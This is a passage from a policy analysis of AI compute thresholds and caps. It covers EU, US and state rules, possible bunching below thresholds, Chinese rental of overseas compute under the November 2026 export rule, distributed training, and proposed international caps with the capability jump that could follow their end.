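The EU's threshold is the lowest. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended to July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent, so shrinking a run does not guarantee that a developer avoids designation. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but must supply the evidence.

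These duties have applied since August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

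The 2023 US executive order, since repealed, set its main threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers above it had to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. The order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ FLOP/s. California's law, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. Developers above it must publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, normally every three months.

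New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and has the same compute threshold and revenue test. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how legislators softened the law in March 2026. The original version set fines of up to $30 million and prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition would have made the notch much larger. The amended law drops it and limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, a 2026 bill, SB 3444, would instead define a frontier model as one that uses more than $100 million of compute. As compute gets cheaper, that threshold would correspond to more FLOP.

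The laws differ in which computing work they count:

| Rule | Line | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Generating synthetic data | Training the teacher in distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes, unless the data are public | No |
| American order (repealed January 2025) | 10²⁶ | Yes | No | No |
| California | 10²⁶ | Yes | Text doesn't mention it | Text doesn't mention it |
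| New York (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Yes | Definition doesn't mention it | No: legislators removed the clause |

The EU rules are the most detailed. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate their total training compute before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if it will exceed the threshold. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for reward models (which score a model's answers during training), tests and exploratory research does not count. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that reports 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 10²⁵ FLOP.

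These exclusions give developers ways to stay below the threshold without giving up much capability. Harned describes one in which a company trains a large teacher model that it never sells or uses in the EU, then distils it into a student trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. New York's original law also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). In the EU, the Commission could still designate a strong student model, but California's definition has no such fallback.

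Companies can also stay below a threshold by splitting the training between them. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an independent company continues the training with 2.9 × 10²⁴. The final model has taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but neither company has crossed a threshold under that test. When the European Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to use more than a third of the original compute, though it thought more might do so in future.

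A developer can also move some of its permitted FLOP from pre-training to reasoning training. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which probably started from the same base model and received additional training in reasoning. That training probably took less than 10% of the base model's compute, yet the score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also spends longer on each answer. The same compute spent on more pre-training would have made little difference. Every FLOP counts equally under these laws, so a threshold gives developers near it a reason to make this shift. Developers also have commercial reasons to make it, so the effect of the law is hard to isolate.

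### How to measure bunching

The standard method compares the number of cases just below a threshold with the number expected without it. Analysts leave out a band around the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the rest of the distribution and use it to estimate the count in the band. An excess below the threshold together with a gap above it suggests bunching. To check whether the law is the cause, they can look for similar bunching at round numbers that no law uses, or in the years before the law existed.

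*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) allows a rough estimate of how many models to expect just below a threshold. It found that between 2017 and 2023, each size class received 8 to 12.6 times as much total training compute as the class one-tenth its size. Each model in the larger class also used about ten times as much compute, so the classes contained roughly the same number of models. The paper's median forecast is that developers will release 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. On a logarithmic scale, a band from half the threshold up to the threshold covers 30% of a factor of ten, so it should contain between four and five models a year.

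If analysts expect four models in that band and find seven, the evidence of an effect is weaker than it looks, because chance alone produces seven or more about 11% of the time if the models arrive independently. Analysts would need to find nine to meet the usual 5% standard. If developers really release seven models for every four expected, analysts would need an expected count of about 14, or roughly three years of releases, to have a good chance of detecting the excess.

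Real data would be worse than this because outsiders don't know exactly how much compute most models took. Epoch AI's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is wider than the whole band. A developer staying below the threshold also has no reason to publish its figure. The Commission can learn more than other outsiders because it can request the technical documentation of many general-purpose models below 10²⁵ FLOP, although not of most open ones.

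More models will make it easier to test whether developers size training runs to stay below a threshold. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶ in April 2025. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ (median 81). They assume that the compute used for AI grows about fourfold a year and that 30–40% of it goes into training models that developers release. The laws could cover fewer models than forecast, because some developers will release only in countries such as China, or more, because companies that modify models may acquire duties too. Kumar and Manning note that the rules might make companies less willing to release models above the thresholds, but their forecast doesn't include that effect.

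### What the training runs show

There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer shrinking a training run to stay below a legal threshold. The closest thing to a pattern is that Epoch AI's training compute estimates for several 2025 models (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b) all fall between 4.0 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under half the EU threshold.

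Bunching is a poor explanation for this group. A developer trying to stay below the EU threshold could have used twice as much compute, even with a margin for error, and would have had good reason to. R1 and Qwen3 came out before the EU duties applied. OpenAI already had larger models above the threshold, so keeping a small open model below it would have done little to reduce the company's obligations. The three Chinese developers were short of chips. DeepSeek's next big model, V4, took about 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training alone, and later training probably carried it over the threshold. If DeepSeek cared much about the threshold, V4 would have been an obvious model to shrink.

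GPT-5 is another possible example. Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the American threshold of 10²⁶ and less than its estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. But no law with a 10²⁶ threshold was in force when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Biden's order had been revoked in January, and California's governor did not sign the state's law until the end of September. GPT-5 was also far above the EU threshold, so staying below 10²⁶ did not exempt it from the EU's rules.

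Technical reasons explain the smaller run better. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs, perhaps because good training text was running short. Companies were also getting more from training models to reason. According to Epoch AI, the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months in 2025, from a small base. OpenAI could therefore improve its models faster by using compute for reasoning training than by making pre-training larger.

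Developers have also freely crossed the higher threshold, as xAI did with Grok 3 and Grok 4. Smaller companies, whose runs attract less attention, could still be keeping theirs just below a threshold.

### How large the stored-up jump could be

The notch formula also implies a limit on how much capability a threshold can store up. If compliance costs $5 million, no developer would cut a run planned at more than 2.2 times the EU line, so repealing the law would increase a run's compute at most 2.2-fold. That is about three and a half months of progress at the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute used in the cap model. The equivalent figure for the 10²⁶ line is about five weeks. By comparison, a two-year cap could store up a 25-fold step in compute.

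A threshold also holds developers back only temporarily, because they can cross it at any time by accepting the requirements that apply above it. Under a cap, the gap between what they train and what they could train keeps growing. If the run a developer would choose without the threshold grows fivefold a year, as frontier runs have, the developer will stay at the EU threshold for about six months before crossing becomes worthwhile. Developers would also cross at different times, so only some of them would be just below the threshold if it were repealed.

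The jump could become larger as compute gets cheaper, or if the duties become much stricter. Cheaper compute brings smaller companies over a fixed FLOP threshold, and the same compliance cost is a heavier burden for them. If compute per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP will cost about $2.2 million in five years. Compliance costs of $5 million would then lead developers to shrink runs planned at up to 3.8 times the threshold, a reduction worth about six months of progress. If complying cost $100 million, ten times today's price of a run at the threshold, developers would shrink runs planned at up to eight times the EU threshold, worth about nine months. New York's original ban on risky deployments could have had a similar effect for some models, and a proposed ban on all runs above a set size would go further.

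Even these jumps would happen behind the frontier. The strongest models are trained with dozens of times more compute than the EU threshold, and their developers already have to comply. If a mid-sized company doubled its training compute after a repeal, it would move closer to the leaders, but no new capability would arrive sooner.

The laws could have a larger effect on where developers release models than on how they train them. Meta's licence for Llama 4 (April 2025) withholds the right to use the models from people and companies based in the EU. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation for a similar earlier decision, although data-protection rules probably mattered more than the compute threshold. Because a withheld model is already trained, a company could release it in Europe within days if the rules changed. Europeans would then get several months of progress at once, but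 people elsewhere would already have had it.

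## Training abroad and renting foreign compute

A developer can also respond to a limit by moving the work somewhere the limit doesn't apply. This is easier in AI than in most industries, because training needs few people on site and the developer can copy the finished model home as a file. American export controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to do this. From October 2022, the controls covered exports of chips but not remote use of them, so an exporter needed a licence to send an H100 to a company in Beijing, while the same company could log in to an H100 in Malaysia.

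### How renting stayed lawful

The gap is older than the chip controls. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes American export rules, concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. It repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, quotes the bureau's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer.

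In October 2023 the bureau began to require licences for advanced chips going to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The rule left unclear whether a chip that a Malaysian company owned and rented to a Chinese one was "for" the Chinese company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest, as data centres there served demand that China could no longer meet by importing chips. Some of the chips were probably smuggled onward, but companies that can rent chips lawfully have much less need to smuggle them.

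The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and renting went on for another eighteen months. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres, and that such training had increased since Washington restricted the H20 chip that April. DeepSeek was an exception because it had built up its own stock of Nvidia chips early. The Wall Street Journal described a Shanghai company, INF Tech, that had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The Financial Times also reported that Tencent had secured most of a cluster of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan.

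The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its rules slightly in 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that opened the way for H200 sales, made licences conditional on checks against unauthorised remote access. Later guidance, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), confirmed that chips destined for a company with a Chinese parent need a licence anywhere outside the United States. Neither the rule nor the guidance clearly covered a foreign operator that bought chips for itself and sold time on them.

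All this weakens the evidence that scarcity made Chinese laboratories efficient, including the evidence that Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to provide. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. If K3 was partly trained on those chips, Moonshot's engineers faced a much milder shortage than if they had relied on H20s.

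### Four sources of Chinese compute

Chinese developers get compute from foreign chips they bought lawfully, Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Analysts disagree about the size of each source, partly because they count different things. The figures below are for different years, so they can't be added up.

| Source | Estimate | Period | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
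| Foreign chips bought lawfully | About 1 million H20s, by analysts' estimates | 2024 | 150,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei alone | 2026 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips | CNAS's median of 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 2024 | Up to 140,000, if most were H100s or similar |
| Chips rented abroad | Tencent's reported cluster in Japan, a single contract | 2025 | 34,000 |

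The range for smuggled chips is wide because smuggled sales go unreported. Estimates also differ for domestic output, which should be easier to count. The Institute for Progress's estimate for 2026 was less than a third of Epoch AI's. Rented compute is harder to count than either because the chips appear in Malaysian or Japanese trade figures, while the customer is named only in a private contract that may go through a reseller.

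The categories also overlap. Huawei's chips count as Chinese-made, although many contain smuggled or stockpiled foreign memory. A data centre in Malaysia that a Chinese company finances could count as owned or rented. An estimate of the chips added in one year will look small beside an estimate of all installed chips. H100-equivalents also undervalue the H20 for running finished models, because its fast memory helps with that task.

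For the overhang question, rented compute matters because access to it can change faster than access to the other sources. A change in American rules can end a Chinese customer's access to rented chips within weeks, and the customer can rent them again just as quickly if the rules are relaxed. Smuggled and domestic chips stay in China whatever the US government does next.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

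The United States closed much of the gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, on 19 November, while the bureau collects comments until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" for AI, as an executive order requires. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip shipments.

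The central provision requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if the sender knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for companies from restricted countries. These are Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, more than 20 in all, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers a data centre that already has its chips and later takes on such customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this change of use counts as a transfer that needs its own licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips.

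Several provisions make it harder, on paper, to stay under the threshold. The rule counts capacity across linked data centres, which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. It classifies companies by their ultimate parent, so the Singapore branch of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. It also covers customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The condition on providing models is very broad, since it can include simply running a model for a customer.

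Chip sellers have to enforce much of this themselves. National Law Review describes their new duty as knowing the customer's customer. They must obtain details of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre won't or can't supply these details, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use.

Operators that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days to continue. According to Lin, guidance dated 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027. Operators that miss it risk "future export restrictions", and WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. The penalty may therefore matter less to an operator that doesn't need more American chips than to one that is still expanding.

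A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to get foreign factories to make chips they have designed.

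The exemptions matter as much as the restrictions:

- The rule doesn't reach data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company renting from an American site is outside its text.
- American ownership exempts a recipient from the five-country requirement, but not from the 12 million TPP control. An American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to serve large Chinese customers.
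- Compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a shop or social network shows its users, needs no licence if the supplier reports it. Any system that generates new content is excluded. Katten points out that the rule's preamble seems to contradict this by giving recommender operators only 90 days.

The recommender exemption lets Chinese internet companies keep using chips that could also train models. If enforcement is weak, or the government later drops the rule, those companies wouldn't need new hardware to start training. The size of this reserve depends on how much of their overseas capacity runs recommendations, which the companies don't publish.

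These rules do not amount to a ban, because the bureau will review applications under the data centre control case by case. But it presumes it will refuse most direct sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Nobody outside the government yet knows how many licences it will grant.

### Whether the rule will last

The rule's legal basis is disputed. The bureau says that its 2023 wording already covered rentals in which a Chinese company was the purchaser or used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the claim that renting had been illegal all along, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about earlier deals "significant but contestable". These statements are hard to reconcile with the 2009 and 2014 opinions, although those opinions were about cloud services in general,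 not chips exported with a particular Chinese customer in mind.

The bureau may also lack the authority for parts of the rule. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let it control access to chips through cloud services, but the bill has not become law, and WilmerHale doubts that the existing statute supports the whole rule. A court could therefore end the control abruptly, which is one of the two conditions for a jump. The other condition, an ability to catch up, is easier to meet here than with chip sales. Chinese laboratories that got H200s tomorrow would have to install and test them, while chips abroad are already running. The new renters of those chips would have to give them up, but a laboratory willing to pay enough could be training within weeks.

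### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers (12 million trillion divided by 16). According to National Law Review, 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, exceed it, as do 223 of the newer B300s or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import more than twice that much computing power every year without a licence.

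At 40% of top speed for 90 days, capacity at the line performs

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about two thirds of the 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V3. A company renting just under the line could train a model of V3's size in a little over four months. Based on DeepSeek's own records, it would take about five months, since V3's 2.788 million chip-hours equal 153 days on 758 chips. The second estimate is longer because DeepSeek got about 34% of its chips' top 16-bit speed, not the 40% assumed in the first.

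| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at the 12 million TPP line |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V4 (pre-training) | About 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

The line therefore leaves room for experiments, fine-tuning and models well behind the frontier, but not for a new flagship. Like any fixed FLOP limit, it becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year since V3 came out, matching V3 now takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or sixteen days of computing at the line.

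The strictness of the threshold also depends on whose use counts toward it. Katten describes it as applying to compute provided to "a" company from a restricted country, while WilmerHale describes it as applying to the access that all covered companies receive at a site or group of linked sites. If five unrelated Chinese customers each rented 200 H100s from one operator, their combined use would require a licence on WilmerHale's reading but not on Katten's. This difference could decide whether small Chinese companies keep their access, and the comment period is an obvious time to settle it.

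The 12 million TPP threshold is far below the contracts that reporters have described. If all the chips are B200s, INF Tech's 2,300 chips come to about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's cluster in Japan comes to about 45 times if Tencent uses all of it.

### The first effects

Reports of trouble at Chinese developers appeared within days. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, says Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed part of the delay on better American defences against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

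Moonshot appears to be more exposed because it rents most of its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It normally puts out a major release about every six months. One source told Reuters that the company expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and estimated that Kimi K4 would come out around the middle of 2027. K3 came out in July 2026, so a six-month gap would have meant releasing K4 in January 2027.

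The doubled interval between releases gives a rough idea of how much of Moonshot's compute is abroad. If each release needs a fixed amount of compute and nothing else delays it, losing half the supply doubles the wait, so at least half of the company's training compute would be overseas. The true share could be lower, because a person familiar with the company also told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed its development, which may account for some of the longer interval. Whoever gave the estimate may also have an interest in making the rule look damaging, since that would help a company lobbying for licences.

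Some effects went beyond what the rule requires. The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, although the rule lets suppliers apply for licences and exempts American-owned recipients there. Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, $150 million would rent about 4,300 chips for a year, or 13 times the line.

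Moonshot is now looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Using compute in Europe avoids the licence that applies to the five listed countries, but the 12 million TPP control applies worldwide, so a large European contract would need a licence too. The larger companies have more alternatives. Alibaba can use processors from its own subsidiary, and Tencent plans to spend much more on Chinese processors.

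It is too early to tell whether the shortage will produce new efficiency methods. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion. The rule was only four days old, so the design must have come from earlier pressures, though it looks like the kind of invention scarcity should produce. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Lin that he expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, while Chinese developers become less vulnerable to supply restrictions over time. Triolo considers 2027 the critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

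### Would developers leave a country with strict rules?

Chinese companies rented compute abroad because a foreign government kept chips from them. But if a developer's own government imposed a cap, it could apply the cap wherever the company trains, just as the November rule applies to Chinese parent companies around the world. The European Union's duties apply to models placed on its market, so training in Singapore doesn't exempt a developer from them. To escape a law that applies wherever it trains, a developer would have to move its headquarters, and probably its owners and many of its staff.

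Companies sometimes move abroad. Manus, which makes AI agents and began in China, shifted its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, when its American funding had drawn scrutiny in Washington. But Manus built its product on other companies' models, whereas a frontier developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips, and most of those are in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found in 2025 that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in its sample and China about 15%. If the same shares applied to the world's 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026, all other countries would have had about 1.5 million. At 40% of top speed, the run 25 times the size of Grok 4's in the earlier cap example would occupy all of them for nearly eight months. At the higher speed implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, it would take nearly six.

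American export rules would also still apply to a company that left. One that moved its headquarters from California to Singapore would lose its exemption from the five-country licence requirement, and the United States could restrict its supply of Nvidia chips further. An American cap would therefore be much harder to escape by moving than the same cap in Britain or Canada, because developers there could move to the United States without losing access to chips. It is harder to predict whether other governments would welcome a developer fleeing an American cap. AI Impacts' worry that a strict American rule would drive out leading firms seems most justified for a cap that lasts long enough for other countries to build large data centres.

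A company seems more likely to keep its headquarters in place and hand restricted work to a foreign partner or a spun-off subsidiary. The bureau expected Chinese firms to do this, and its rule requires checks on indirect ownership and control to catch corporate restructurings. A domestic cap that covered only the company named on the training run would encourage the same response.

### Training spread over many small sites

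Some limits depend on how much computing power is at one site. Biden's order covered clusters able to perform 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equal to about 100,000 H100s. If developers can train one model across several smaller sites, such a limit becomes less effective.

Splitting training between sites is difficult because chips working on one model must regularly combine their updates, usually after every training step. For a model with V3's 671 billion parameters, a full set of updates in 16-bit numbers takes up about 1.3 trillion bytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about 107 seconds to send. If a training step takes 20 seconds, two sites that exchanged updates after every step would spend most of their time waiting.

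In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a way around this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their changes. If they do this every 500 steps, the same 107-second exchange follows 10,000 seconds of computing, a loss of about 1%. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same number of FLOP, especially when many sites take part.

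The public demonstrations are small. In 2024, Prime Intellect, an American company, used a version of the method to train a model of 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. By the six-operations rule, the run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a fiftieth of V3's total. The chips were busy more than 80% of the time, which is encouraging for larger runs, but a model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs many chips at each site and has to move much more data between sites.

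How much splitting a training run among sites weakens a legal limit depends mostly on how low the limit is. A developer with 100,000 H100s could divide them among ten sites of 10,000, each a tenth of the size Biden's order covered. This is plausible because large companies already own sites of this size and can lay fast links between them. The November limit is more than 130 times lower than the order's. Doing Grok 4's run in 90 days at sites just under it would take more than 200 sites, and drift between the copies of the model would probably ruin the result with far fewer.

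The rule's treatment of linked data centres is also unclear. Sites that exchange model updates every few hours seem to share resources as a unified whole, but the definition seems written for ordinary cloud networks, and no court or official guidance appears to have applied it to this kind of training. Enforcement would be harder if different operators owned the sites, because each seller would see only its own contract.

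A cap on total training FLOP doesn't have this legal gap, because it counts the computation wherever the chips are. Splitting a run across sites would still make it harder to detect. If developers could train larger models this way while a cap was in force, the overhang would be smaller when the cap ended, but the cap would also have done less to slow them down.

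## Setting, adjusting and lifting a cap

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed that countries ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a longer draft at MIRI, where Barnett works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The size of any jump after a cap would depend on where the cap is set, whether it is raised or lowered, what it counts and how it ends.

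### The level

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in the MIRI draft with those in three other proposals from 2025, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The table adds the 2023 treaty and converts computing speeds into H100s.

| Proposal | Training compute banned above | Training compute regulated above | Cluster speed banned above | Cluster speed regulated above |
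|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues (2025) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

The bans at 10²⁷ FLOP would not have stopped any known training run when they were proposed, since even Grok 4 used only half that much. The MIRI draft's ban starts at 1/500 of Grok 4's compute and less than a third of DeepSeek-V3's. Scher and colleagues chose such a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute would make a model dangerous, and to leave a margin in case methods improve.

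The draft would require anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100s to keep it in a monitored facility. This hardware limit is consistent with the draft's FLOP limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models, because developers have released many of them openly and can't recall them. By Epoch AI's estimates, turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took about six times that much compute.

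A cap far below the frontier doesn't necessarily lead to a larger jump. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using models from before the agreement. If the cap ended, developers could repeat runs of Grok 4's size, but the best available model would improve only once they did larger runs or used better methods.

Miotti's treaty is different because it bans the possession and use of systems above the line as well as their development. It would ban GPT-4 and every frontier model since. If the cap then ended, training compute could rise 500-fold just to return to Grok 4's level. That equals about 27 months of progress at the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute used in the cap model. All of it would be catch-up, but people would have to adjust to it again all at once.

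### Which way the line should move

Miotti expects dangerous systems to need less compute over time because methods keep improving. The treaty would have countries meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, and its summary says both thresholds will have to come down.

If AI methods improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 10²¹ FLOP in a little over six years to keep covering the same models. That is half the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The hardware threshold would have to fall as well, because after five years sixteen H100s could complete the smallest run banned by then in three days.

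But if a cap is supposed to end without a jump, its line has to rise towards what developers could train without it. Suppose the line changes by a factor g each year, while the hardware available for the largest run grows by h. When the cap ends after T years, training compute can increase by a factor of

(h / g)ᵀ

The table shows four versions of a two-year cap that starts at the frontier. As in the cap model, h is 5 and methods improve threefold a year, with or without the cap.

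| The line each year | Growth in effective compute during the cap | Step when the cap ends | The step in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls threefold | None | 225-fold | 24 |
| Stays fixed | 9-fold | 25-fold | 14 |
| Rises twofold | 36-fold | 6-fold | 8 |
| Rises fourfold | 144-fold | 1.6-fold | 2 |

All four lines end at the same 225-fold total. The falling line stops AI progress for two years, then allows two years of progress at once. The line that rises fourfold causes almost no jump, but it also hardly slows progress.

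To get out of this conflict, governments would have to slow the growth of the hardware and training methods that accumulate while the cap is in place. The MIRI draft tries to do this by letting its governing council limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest expansion, and by restricting research on better chips and training methods. If these rules held both hardware and methods to 1.2-fold growth a year, lowering the cap to keep capability constant would leave only a twofold step after two years, worth about three months. That growth rate is an optimistic assumption, and achieving it would require governments to control much more than training runs.

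A yearly review may be too slow, because methods could improve threefold between meetings. In the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

### What the cap counts

A cap on single training runs lets chips, algorithms and data keep growing. felipecalerof would add a yearly cap on the total compute each company can spend on research and development. Since final training runs take only about a tenth of that compute, the yearly cap would cover most of the work in which companies find better methods. The cap on single runs would remain as a backstop, partly to stop a company from putting its whole research allowance into one run.

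Just below the research cap, companies would pay a tax that rises with their research compute and applies only above an amount large enough to spare small firms. felipecalerof reasons that caps suit catastrophic risks, where harm may begin abruptly at some level of capability, while taxes suit harms that grow smoothly. A tax also reduces the buildup of pressure, because companies with valuable uses for more compute can pay for it. For the same reason, a tax at a fixed rate restrains companies less as AI becomes more profitable. A company could also earn a larger research allowance by getting approval for a safety case, a structured argument that its work is safe.

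Suppose a research cap stayed fixed for two years while a company's research compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year. By the end, the company would have 16% of the research compute it would have had without the cap. Under the earlier estimates of how easily researchers can replace compute, its methods would be improving at between a third and half of the usual rate, or at 16% of that rate if researchers can't replace compute at all. The gains from better methods would shrink while the company's reserve of chips, mostly used to serve customers, kept growing.

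This per-company limit is harder to enforce than one on single runs. A company could label research as customer use or split itself into several firms. felipecalerof would count any compute a company controls that benefits its research, including synthetic data generation, and check the total against the company's own records. He also notes that per-company limits hold back only the leaders, so the firms behind them catch up.

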